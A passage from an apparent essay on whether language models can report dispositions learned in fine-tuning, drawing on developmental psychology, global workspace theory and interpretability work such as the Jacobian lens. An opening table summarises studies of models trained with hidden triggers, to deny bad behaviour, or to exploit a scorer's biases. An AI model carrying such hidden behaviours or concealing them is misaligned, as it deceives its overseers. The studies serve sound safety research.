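| Random weights for 100 characters | Qwen3, five sizes | The weights, at 32 billion parameters | The weights, at 14 billion or fewer after training on all layers |
| Simple rules for labelling strings | GPT-3 | Sometimes the right rule out of two | The rule in its own words (0%) |
| To take risks only after a trigger | GPT-4o; Gemma 3 12B | Sometimes that a trigger exists (GPT-4o) | Which trigger; for Gemma, that there is one |
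| To avoid five ingredients | Llama 3.1 8B | What it would cook with (88% accurate) | The banned ingredients (0.16 of 5) |
| Bad behaviour it was trained to deny | Llama 3.3 70B, with adapter | The behaviour, at least once, in 50 of 56 models | The behaviour, in the other 6 |
| To answer harmful requests in code | Llama 3.3 70B, with adapter | That it complies, at least once, in 7 of 9 models | The code |
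| To exploit a scorer's biases | Llama 3.3 70B, with adapter | 16 of its 52 habits | The aim behind them |

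## Representational redescription: how a mastered skill becomes statable

The largest Qwen3 model learned to choose for its characters well before it could report their preferences. Children often learn in the same order, doing something correctly for years before they can explain it. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that after children master a skill, they recode what they know into new formats, a process she called representational redescription. They can state the knowledge once it reaches a format that speech can use. Her theory is the most developed version of the idea that people can't report some of what they know because it is in the wrong format.

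### Four levels

In her 1992 book *Beyond Modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith set out four levels at which a child can hold the same piece of knowledge.

| Level | Format | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| I (implicit) | A procedure that runs from start to finish | Perform the skill, but not use its parts separately |
| E1 | A simplified summary of the procedure | Connect it with other knowledge, without being conscious of it or able to state it |
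| E2 | A format open to consciousness but not to speech | Think about it |
| E3 | A format close to language | State it |

Karmiloff-Smith illustrated E1 with a zebra. A child who recodes it as a striped animal loses the exact pattern of the stripes but can now connect the animal with a zebra crossing. E2 has the least support. Karmiloff-Smith had no studies that separated it from E3, and she mostly treated the two as one level. Someone who can sketch a problem but not explain it might be at E2. She also accepted that knowledge a child acquires in words may start at E3.

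Recoding adds a level of representation without removing the earlier ones. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* describes the result as a set of levels from which a person can use whichever suits the task. On this account, a child who can explain how to balance a block can still do it by feel.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children start recoding a skill once their performance is stable, without anyone prompting them, whereas Piaget thought that they progress when something conflicts with what they believe. The process starts afresh for each skill, so age matters only indirectly. Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, describes the outcome as information in a system becoming "explicit knowledge to that system". John Anderson's account of skills describes the opposite change, in which practice turns a stated fact into a procedure. Both could be right, since people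 learn to tie their shoes from instructions but learn their first language without any.

### Blocks, articles and two-headed people

Her best-known evidence comes from a study with Bärbel Inhelder in which children balanced wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end because of their shape or a hidden weight. *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivisim* (Thomas and Johnson, 2025) reports that four- and five-year-olds balanced the blocks by feel, moving each one along the bar, letting go and catching it until it stayed. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects. They believed that things balance at their middle and kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight first, and some could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

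Suppose there are six ordinary blocks and four weighted ones. A younger child who goes by feel can eventually balance all ten, while an older child who always tries to balance blocks at the middle balances six. But the older child has learned a single idea that covers most blocks and helps her decide where to start with a new one. Her accuracy drops because the idea leaves out what she could feel, and recovers when she includes weight in the idea. Children do something similar with English verbs, saying "thought", then sometimes "thinked", then "thought" again.

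A study of how French-speaking children use words such as "a", "the" and "my" is better evidence for a stage between mastery and explanation. Children began to use the right forms at four or five. Later they began to stop and correct themselves mid-sentence, so they must have been comparing their words with something, even though they couldn't yet say what. Later still, they could give reasons. One eight-year-old explained that they had said "the book" because there was only one.

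Children in the middle phase could also make new errors. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, gives the example of "un mouchoir", which can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A child might start saying "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", to mark the difference, and later drop the "de". She would then speak as she had at first, but in Karmiloff-Smith's view her speech would rest on different knowledge.

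In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a person, a house or an animal, and then to draw one that doesn't exist. Four- to six-year-olds changed the size or shape of the parts but drew them in the usual order. Eight- to ten-year-olds also moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, such as by drawing a creature that was half human and half animal. She concluded that the younger children could run a drawing routine but not rearrange it.

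To check that the younger children weren't just less inventive, she asked eight of them to draw a person with two heads. She expected them to fail. Seven of the eight drew a second head but then went on to draw a second body, with its own arms and legs. They kept starting again because they were unhappy with the result, so they could tell something was wrong but couldn't fix it.

### Objections from developmental psychology

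These studies are better evidence for the order in which abilities appear than for recoding. A six-year-old's theory that blocks balance at their middles need not be a recoded version of what she could feel at four, since she could have worked it out by watching blocks. Carassa and Tirassa argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model concerns how people use knowledge rather than how they represent it. If so, the children who drew two bodies may have known as much about bodies as older children did, but been worse at using that knowledge.

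Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, ran her own drawing and block-balancing studies and concluded that the details of the theory were neither consistent nor plausible. She kept the idea that flexibility depends on how people represent what they know, but proposed that children form new representations of their own behaviour and surroundings instead of operating directly on the old ones, much as the sugar-factory operator works out a rule by watching what she does. A child's explanation would then be an inference from her behaviour, and the skill itself could remain as inaccessible as before.

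The theory's central terms are also vague. *Beyond representational redescription*, a 1997 commentary, argues that several of them, including behavioural success, are hard to define. This is a serious problem for a theory about timing, because if researchers can't say when a child has mastered balancing, they can't check that recoding begins afterwards.

It is also unclear whether success drives the change. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning* (Weber, Reuter and Leuchter, 2020) describes an alternative tradition in which children adjust their theories when they meet evidence that doesn't fit, such as a weighted block falling off the bar. Karmiloff-Smith's account explains the move to the middle theory better than the move away from it, since the younger children were already succeeding by feel, but children who gave up the theory had seen it fail.

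Thomas and Johnson ask why adults never become able to state some things they mastered long ago, such as the complexities of syntax. Tolkien's mother had ordered adjectives consistently and correctly for decades. If stability were enough to start the recoding, she should have been able to give her son the rule. Karmiloff-Smith acknowledged that her framework was underspecified and eventually gave up the particular phases and levels she had proposed in 1986.

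### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for it

In 1987 McClelland presented a neural network that he had trained to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. It reproduced the order in which children learn, first considering only the number of weights and later also their distance from the middle. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but not redescription, which she thought mattered more.

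Annette Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark criticized ordinary neural networks in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). Such a network's knowledge lies in its connection weights and takes effect only when an input arrives. The network cannot examine that knowledge, compare it with what it has learned about another task, or reuse a piece of it. Karmiloff-Smith and Clark argued that learning in these networks ends at the point where children start to redescribe what they have learned.

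McClelland accepts the criticism and describes an attempt to answer it. In 2020 he and Andrew Lampinen published a system in which a pattern of activation sets the connection weights of a network that plays a game. That pattern serves as a description of what the network knows, and a second network can operate on it. The second network learned to turn winning strategies into losing ones, much as people can lose on purpose when asked, and could then do this for games it had not practised the change on. But McClelland points out that Lampinen supplied the redescription step himself, whereas children are thought to do it on their own. McClelland knew of no network that did.

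Language models are a harder case for Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's sentences. A model trained on risky choices can call itself a risk-taker. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning only pushed the model's activations towards a concept it already had a word for, so nothing needed recoding.

### Strength instead of format

Axel Cleeremans, who worked with McClelland on networks that learn artificial grammars, has a rival account in which knowledge becomes reportable as its quality improves, without any change of format. In a 2002 paper with Luis Jiménez, he described quality as a combination of strength, stability and distinctiveness. Roughly, these are how active a pattern is, how long it lasts, and how little it overlaps with other patterns. Low-quality knowledge can affect behaviour without being reportable. Higher-quality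 knowledge can be reported and controlled, and with a great deal of practice it becomes strong enough to guide behaviour without attention.

Weak knowledge might affect choices but not reports. Suppose that some learning adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the right answer. In a choice between two options that were equally likely before, the right one now comes up 60% of the time, which a researcher will notice over a few hundred trials. If the question is open-ended and has 1,000 equally likely answers before learning, the same increase raises the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.15%. Raising it to 50% would take an increase of about 6.9 in the log-odds. Further learning could therefore make the knowledge reportable long after it began to affect choices, without any recoding.

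Cleeremans later added that the system must also learn about its own states, since it can have a strong, stable representation without knowing that it does. In *Know Thyself* (2010), Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Cleeremans simulated this with two networks. One learned a task, and the other received information about the first one's state and learned to bet high or low on whether the first network's answer was right.

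They used this design to simulate the betting experiments of Persaud and colleagues, one of which involved an artificial grammar, and the results fitted the human data well. When the first network had learned the grammar only weakly, it sorted strings better than chance, but the second network still bet poorly. With stronger learning, the bets improved too.

Part of such an improvement may not require access to the first network's state. If the first network is right 90% of the time, a second network that always bets high will win 90% of its bets. Even perfect betting would show only what Dienes and Scott call judgment knowledge, because a network can learn when an answer is right without learning why. The simulation is therefore a better model of confidence than of explanation. The second network also learned from feedback on its bets, which language models don't ordinarily get.

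### Recovering hidden preferences

To compare the two accounts, researchers need a disposition they can measure as precisely as a report about it. Plunkett and colleagues used preferences with numerical weights. They invented 100 agents, each facing one kind of decision, and gave each agent five random weights between −100 and 100. Every attribute is scaled to a common range, and an agent chooses the option with the higher weighted total, as in the simplest model of how people chose rental homes. Suppose Macbeth is choosing a condo and has weights of 80 for quiet, −40 for floor space, and zero for everything else. A condo that scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for space gets 72 − 20 = 52. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 gets 32 − 36 = −4, so Macbeth chooses the first.

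The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, without ever showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them using logistic regression, which assumes that

$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of options $a$ and $b$ on attribute $i$, and finds the weights $w_i$ that make the observed choices most probable. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Because the models hadn't learned the intended weights perfectly, the researchers compared the reports with the estimated ones. That comparison produced the correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.50.

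In a second round, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best figures for people. Reports also improved for agents the models had never trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. For these agents, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

The second round resembles what Cleeremans has in mind, since feedback on some reports about the models' preferences improved other reports. But the models may have learned something simpler, such as how to turn a vague leaning into a number between −100 and 100. The same common-sense picture of Valjean could guide both the choice and the report. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that instilling the weights may also have instilled a disposition to report them accurately, but they don't claim that the models introspected.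 They tested the models only after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the ability to choose came before the ability to report.

### From step 1000 to step 3000

Atkinson and colleagues used the same kind of preferences but tested their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model throughout training. They trained it only on choices, never on reports.

| Correlation | Step 1000 | Step 3000 |
|---|---|---|
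| Intended weights and choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Choices and reports (faithfulness) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Choosing came before reporting, as Karmiloff-Smith would expect. But choosing was measured with a correlation, which ignores scale, so weights of 10, −5 and 2 score the same as weights of 100, −50 and 20. The preferences could have become several times stronger between the two steps with little effect on the first row. Cleeremans would expect this strengthening to make them reportable, and these figures can't rule out that explanation.

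Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest Qwen3 model described their own choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Early in fine-tuning this agreement collapsed, and only the largest model began to recover it. A likely explanation is that training had changed the models' choices but had not yet changed their reports to match. The drop resembles the dip in block balancing, except that the children got worse at the task itself, because they had begun to act on a theory, while the models' choices kept improving.

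When the researchers let the large model reason in writing before it answered, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout, though they tried this in only one run. Reasoning may have helped the model access its new preferences. It may also have made the choices and the reports follow the same written argument, which would keep them in agreement even if the model had no access to those preferences.

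Training doesn't always produce mastery first and access later. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the two scores either rose together or faithfulness stayed low. The Qwen3 run was also a favourable case, because the researchers picked its settings from 15 random trials using a score that counted faithfulness.

### Where the preferences moved

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between the two versions of the large Qwen3 model. They removed the fine-tuning's corrections from successive layers to find where the preferences disappeared. This happened five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately than in the version from step 1000. Gemma also seemed to store its preferences earlier when it reported well, even though it had shown no delay. Accurate reports were therefore more consistently associated with early storage than with late emergence.

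The 14-billion-parameter model reported better when the researchers trained only its early layers, which is evidence that the location of training affects self-report. Training only some layers also changes fewer weights, so the researchers ran the reverse experiment and trained only the later layers. Faithfulness was then near zero or negative. The strength of learning alone doesn't explain this well, because training only the early layers, if anything, slowed the model's learning of the choices.

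Cleeremans's idea of stability might explain the shift, though he did not develop it for transformers. In a 64-layer model, a preference added to the residual stream at layer 38 is available to about 25 more layers, and one added at layer 49 to about 15. The shift could be a change in where the preference appears, as Atkinson and colleagues describe it, or an increase in how long the preference lasts during the computation.

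Their comparison of 32 pairs of adapters, each trained on a single new character, is more informative about format. Choosing and reporting relied on more of the same parts in the accurate reporters than in the others (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others. So in the accurate reporters, the preferences behind the choices seem to have moved to the layer that reporting already relied on.

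The researchers also tested more directly whether the tasks share machinery, by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. The relationship between similarity and faithfulness is much weaker within a single model, with a correlation of only 0.20 across the 100 characters in the version from step 1000.

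This kind of sharing is some evidence against redescription. If the model had recoded a copy for speech and kept the original for choosing, training should have left two representations in different formats, and the two tasks should have come to rely on different parts of the model. Instead, the accurate reporters showed more overlap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a similarity of 0.34 is low enough that the two tasks could still use many separate parts.

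The new characters raise another difficulty. Each adapter trained for only 24 steps, yet with one added, the step-3000 model accurately reported the new character's preferences straight away. The researchers had kept only pairs with a clear contrast, so these results don't show how often this happens. But in these cases the model didn't have to repeat mastery and then recoding for each character. It seems to have learned to store such preferences in a form that already suited reporting.

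### What no result shows yet

None of these experiments shows a new format. Atkinson and colleagues found that preferences had moved, but say they can't explain why. A preference that the model can't use in speech at layer 49 might be usable at layer 38 in exactly the same form. To show recoding, researchers would have to find two representations of the same preference in one model. They would also have to show that the one that produces the reports is simpler, as E1 should be, and that disabling it leaves the choices intact.

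No result shows an internal drive to recode, either. Karmiloff-Smith's children begin recoding when they succeed, but language models learn from errors, so a model that predicted every answer with certainty would receive no further corrections. The Qwen3 model was still improving when its reports became accurate, and every change in it came from the choices that the researchers kept training it on. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained to make models describe their habits also came from outside the models. A fairer test would stop the examples once a model had mastered the choices, continue training it only on text it wrote itself, and check whether its reports improved.

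It is also unproven that these models meet Cleeremans's requirement that a system learn about its own states. Lindsey lists four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words, which Lindsey did not show directly in Claude. Atkinson and colleagues provide evidence for the first three conditions, but the models that reported accurately could meet those by turning a preference straight into a number, without representing it as their own.

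Karmiloff-Smith's drawing study suggests a way to test for redescription without relying on reports. Researchers could ask the model to choose as Gregor Samsa would if he had come to love noisy washing machines but kept his other tastes. If the model can only run its choosing routine as a whole, it should struggle, like the children who drew a second body. If the version from step 3000 could change that one preference and the version from step 1000 could not, that would be evidence of the flexibility that redescription is supposed to bring.

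## Global availability: why some mental contents can be reported and others cannot

On Karmiloff-Smith's account, children have to recode a skill before they can talk about it. Global workspace theory explains how people report things without any recoding. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in a 1988 book on consciousness, and a group of neuroscientists in Paris later worked out how a brain might implement it. On this theory, people can put something into words when their brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech. Its defenders also hold that being conscious of something is just having it available in this way. Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject that claim, but the theory's explanation of reports can be judged separately.

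### From many processes to one broadcast

The theory has four steps:

1. Many specialised processes work at the same time, each on its own kind of information. One recognises faces, another parses sentences, and another keeps the body upright. Mostly they cannot use one another's results.
2. These processes compete for entry to a workspace that holds very little. As Dehaene (2026) summarises Baars's model, only one coalition of them gets in at any moment.
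3. Attention strengthens the winner. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, describe neurons with long connections, especially common towards the front of the brain, that send signals back to the process that excited them. Each then keeps the other active.
4. The workspace makes the winning content available to the other processes, including those for long-term memory, evaluation, movement and speech.

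No supervisor picks the winner. Workspace neurons fluctuate at random, and the person's goals and surroundings favour some patterns over others.

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) uses a car's fuel warning light as an example. When the light comes on, nothing else in the car changes, and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its map. A driver who notices the light can remember it, mention it to a passenger and change her route.

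People can report only what reaches their speech system, which is close to a truism. The more substantial claim is that whatever reaches speech also reaches memory, planning and reasoning, so people can use anything they can report for new purposes too. Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001 that the global workspace makes information available in its original format, so a person needs no second copy of it and there is little need for redescription.

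### Words and numbers that people don't see

The best evidence for the division between reportable and unreportable mental contents comes from masked priming. A researcher flashes a word or number for a few hundredths of a second between masking images. People say they saw nothing, but the word or number affects how they respond to the next thing they see.

In a 1998 experiment, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues had people press a key with one hand if a number was larger than five and with the other if it was smaller. Before each visible number, they showed another that was masked so that people wouldn't see it. People responded faster when both numbers called for the same hand. The masked number also activated the motor cortex, which controls movement, before people made their main response. Their brains had applied an instruction invented for the experiment to a number they hadn't seen.

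Slides published by the Collège de France describe a 2001 brain-imaging study that compared seen and unseen words. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds, and people could read it unless it was surrounded by masks. The visible words produced a stronger response in the left fusiform gyrus, an area involved in reading, and also activated a network across parietal and frontal regions.

People seem much less able to use unseen information for anything new. In an experiment by Philip Merikle and colleagues, the word RED or GREEN appeared before a string of red or green symbols, and people named the colour of the symbols. People are normally faster when the word and the colour match, but here the two differed on 75% of trials, so it helped to expect the opposite colour. People learned to do this and became faster on the mismatches, but only when they could see the word. When the word was masked,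 they were still faster on the matches.

The boundary between what seen and unseen stimuli can do is less sharp than it once looked. In 2001 Dehaene and Naccache predicted that an unseen stimulus could never select which task the brain performs. By 2017 Dehaene and colleagues were citing experiments in which unseen cues influenced the choice of task and the inhibition of a movement. They describe such effects as small, variable and short-lived. That may be right, but the claim that unseen cues have only weak effects is harder to test than the claim that they have none.

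The evidence also depends on people not having seen the masked item, so the doubts that Shanks and St. John raised about unconscious learning apply here too. Researchers can test people on hundreds of masked items, which makes noise less of a problem than in most implicit learning studies. But Dehaene and Naccache still treat people's own reports as the crucial measure, which will not satisfy critics who want an objective one.

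### Ignition

When people notice a stimulus, their brain activity increases suddenly after about 250 milliseconds, amplifies itself, spreads across the brain and then persists. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe this response, which they call ignition, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* An unseen stimulus causes only a brief wave of activity in specialised areas. If the stimulus is exactly at the threshold of visibility, the same image sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, so the responses fall into two groups with little in between.

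A simple feedback loop shows why the response might be all-or-none. Let $a_t$ be the activity of the workspace at step $t$, from 0 to 1, and $s_t$ the strength of the stimulus. With invented numbers,

$$a_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a_t + s_t - 0.5)}}$$

The activity at each step feeds the next one. Suppose the workspace starts at 0 and a stimulus of strength 0.4 arrives:

| Step | Activity if the stimulus lasts one step | Activity if it lasts two steps |
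|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The activity caused by the shorter stimulus dies away. The longer stimulus is no stronger, but it raises the activity above the level at which the loop can sustain itself, so the activity stays high after the stimulus ends. Dehaene and Naccache obtained the same pattern in 2001 from a slightly larger simulated network.

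Cleeremans's account, in which knowledge becomes reportable as its quality improves, suggests a more gradual change. Averaged data make gradual change hard to distinguish from all-or-none ignition, because full ignition on half the trials and none on the rest gives the same average as a half-strength response on every trial. Researchers therefore have to look at single trials.

The workspace also holds very little at once. In experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, many people busy with a difficult visual task failed to notice something else on the screen, in some conditions even a large black circle shown at the centre of their vision for 700 milliseconds. When people have to deal with two things in quick succession, attending to the first can delay awareness of the second by hundreds of milliseconds. Similarly, position could have influenced the passers-by who chose the rightmost stockings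 while the fabric, or whatever they thought they were judging, occupied the workspace.

### Why a learned rule stays out

A masked word is briefly active in the brain but loses the competition. By contrast, much of what people know, including most learned rules, exists only in the strength of the connections between neurons. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) argue that the workspace can't take up information stored this way, because it takes up only information present in the firing of neurons that have connections both to and from it. In their example, syntax, we can become aware that a sentence is ungrammatical, because that judgment is an active state, but we can't inspect the connections that produced it. By this reasoning, Tolkien's mother could report that the dragon phrase was wrong but not why.

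People can report fairly reliably on slow, deliberate procedures, because the goals and intermediate results are active at the time. For example, someone multiplying 32 by 47 can say that she started with 2 times 7, but she can't say how she knew that this makes 14.

Practice moves a skill out of the workspace. When people have to name a verb for each noun they see, the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, two areas towards the front of the brain, are active at first. This activity disappears with practice and returns as soon as new nouns appear. Whether a task needs the workspace therefore depends little on its complexity. Most people need a moment's thought to subtract 8 from 21, which is trivial for a computer, but they read a word without effort even though reading takes a great deal of computation. The theory thus explains why the experienced golfers remembered little about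 the putts they had just made.

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from masking experiments, which show how active information can fail to enter the workspace. They reveal little about knowledge that isn't active. Calling such knowledge "not broadcast" doesn't fully explain why it can't be reported, because there is nothing to broadcast until something turns it into activity.

The distinction applies to language models better than most of the anatomy does. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which correspond roughly to connections, and the model can report a disposition only if the question produces activations that reflect it. Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for something like a workspace in models' activations.

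### Global availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene and colleagues argued in 2017 that the word "consciousness" covers two abilities. Global availability means that information is open to many processes at once, so a person can recall it, act on it and talk about it. Self-monitoring means that a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely an answer is to be right.

Global availability and self-monitoring can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it, so some process in them monitors errors that they can't report. Conversely, people can recall and describe a memory but feel more certain of it than they should.

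Reporting one's own disposition generally requires information about oneself that is available to speech. A woman choosing between two bets can say that the second looks better as long as that impression is available to speech. To say that she tends to take risks, she also needs information about herself, which she could get by remembering her past bets, just as she might remember someone else's.

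Most of the evidence for self-monitoring concerns whether people know how well they are doing. Dehaene and colleagues describe one-and-a-half-year-olds who pointed to the box they thought held a toy, then searched for longer if they had chosen correctly. Robert Siegler found in 1988 that children know which arithmetic methods they can use and how fast and error-prone each is. This is closer to self-description, but it is still knowledge of how a method performs rather than of what a choice depends on. In Dienes and Scott's terms, a person could monitor herself very well and still have only judgment knowledge.

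### Rivals and a joint test

Some other theories of consciousness describe something closer to self-monitoring than to broadcast. On higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped to develop, a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in it. In Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. Victor Lamme holds that signals looping back within sensory areas are enough for experience. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with how far a system's parts form a unified whole, regardless of what the system can report.

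Lamme, the philosopher Ned Block and five others replied to the 2017 paper, arguing that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues answered that this claim assumes what is in dispute.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and integrated information theory that supporters of both had helped to design. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, because the contents of the workspace would have to change. The researchers mostly didn't find it. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the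 picture was visible, and that prediction failed too.

Workspace theorists could reply that people had lost interest in the picture before it vanished. Prefrontal activity in the study also carried little information about some visible details, such as which way a face was turned. I think this is harder for a theory of report to explain, because people can easily say which way a face is turned. But the recordings may have missed a signal.

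### States that cannot combine with beliefs

The philosopher Stephen Stich had made a similar distinction in 1978, without brain data, between beliefs and the states that a mind uses to process grammar. Suppose that a linguist's brain stores some rule of English, and that she believes Chomsky must be wrong if English has that rule. If she also believed that English had the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky was wrong, but merely having it stored in her language system does not lead her to that conclusion. Stich called such stored states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

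Gareth Evans made a related point in 1981. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from her children or give it to an enemy, depending on what else she wants and believes. An animal that has learned to avoid a food may be unable to use what it has learned in any other way. On this view, a belief can serve many purposes, while a state of tacit knowledge serves only one. This is close to global availability, but Stich and Evans were describing how a state relates to other beliefs, whereas workspace theorists propose a mechanism for global availability.

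Martin Davies asked in 1990 when a neural network has tacit knowledge of a rule, rather than just behaving in line with it. His main condition, causal systematicity, requires one internal component to account for all the outputs that fall under the rule. The network's inputs and outputs must also have meanings, and inputs of the same kind must share an internal feature that activates the component. Davies thought ordinary neural networks failed to meet this last condition. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared feature.

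Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models meet a looser version of it. They give similar words similar vectors, and she thinks this is enough to send related inputs through the same component. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed a small part of one layer of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model also gave the new location when they rephrased the question, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one sentence.

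Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in layers other than those where Meng's method had located the fact, so it is uncertain whether the model stores the fact in the edited part.

Tacit knowledge in her sense also differs from implicit knowledge, since GPT-J could state where the Eiffel Tower was. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The new fact had combined with others, which Stich and Evans thought tacit states could not do. So the experiment supports the claim that one component underlies many answers, but it isn't an example of a state isolated from inference.

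The two ideas would be more useful as tests of the recipe model. If a single learned component makes the model leave out all five ingredients, removing that component should bring all five back. If the model learned five separate swaps, researchers should be able to remove the garlic swap without affecting the others. To test for isolation, they could adapt Stich's example by telling the model that a certain restaurant never hires cooks who leave out garlic, then asking whether the restaurant would hire it. If the habit is cut off from inference, the model should answer as it did before fine-tuning.

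## Reportable and unreportable representations inside a transformer

Researchers can record and change every activation in a language model, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used this access to look for something like a workspace in the company's Claude models. Their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that the models have a small set of representations that they can put into words, keep active when told to, and reason with, and that most of the models' processing happens outside this set.

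### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to read the residual stream at a middle layer. It treats the vector as if it had come from the last layer and turns it into scores for the next token. This works fairly well late in the network but often gives gibberish earlier, because later layers change how the vector encodes information.

The Jacobian lens adds an estimate of what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the vector $h_{l,t}$, at layer $l$ and position $t$, would change the final layer's vectors at that position and every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these rates of change a Jacobian. The researchers averaged the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

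$$J_l = \underset{\text{passages},\; t,\; u \geq t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{l,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $u$ is either position $t$ itself or a later one.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_l$ and apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

Here $W_U$ is the table that turns a final vector into a score for every token, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of words.

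An invented example shows the reason for averaging. Suppose a certain pattern of activation raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten passages. In one of them, which asks for a capital city, it also raises "Paris" by 6. Judged by that passage alone, the pattern seems to mean "Paris", but averaged over all ten, it adds 1 to "France" and 0.6 to "Paris". Averaging therefore favours words that the pattern makes the model ready to say in general over words that it promotes in one context. Because the average also covers later positions, the favoured words can include ones the model would say only if asked.

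*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" as the top word at layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. The comparison covers only one prompt, but it reproduced the reading outside Anthropic.

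The lens gives every token its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so adding enough J-lens vectors together could produce any activation, and everything would count as reportable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. Across layers, this component never explained more than about 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

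With layers numbered by depth from 0 to 100, the readings are mostly noise up to about 38. From there to about 92, they often correspond to abstract concepts that persist from one word to the next, and in the last few layers they shift to the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

So far this makes the J-space only a list of words the model might say. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues changed its contents. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and just before the answer "Soccer" ranked high in the lens reading. They then altered the activation $h$ as follows:

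$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V$ holds the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", $c$ records how much of each the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of soccer and 1 of rugby would end up with 1 of soccer and 5 of rugby, and nothing else would change. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

They also built a vector for each concept using Lindsey's method, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they used that component for the swap, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector and 88% for the pure J-lens vectors.

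The researchers had scaled the two parts to the same size, which favours the J-space component because it holds only 6.5% of the variance and would normally be about a quarter as long as the whole vector. But another check supports the same conclusion. When they held the concept's J-space readings at their original values, the rest of the vector had no effect. Its 5% had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

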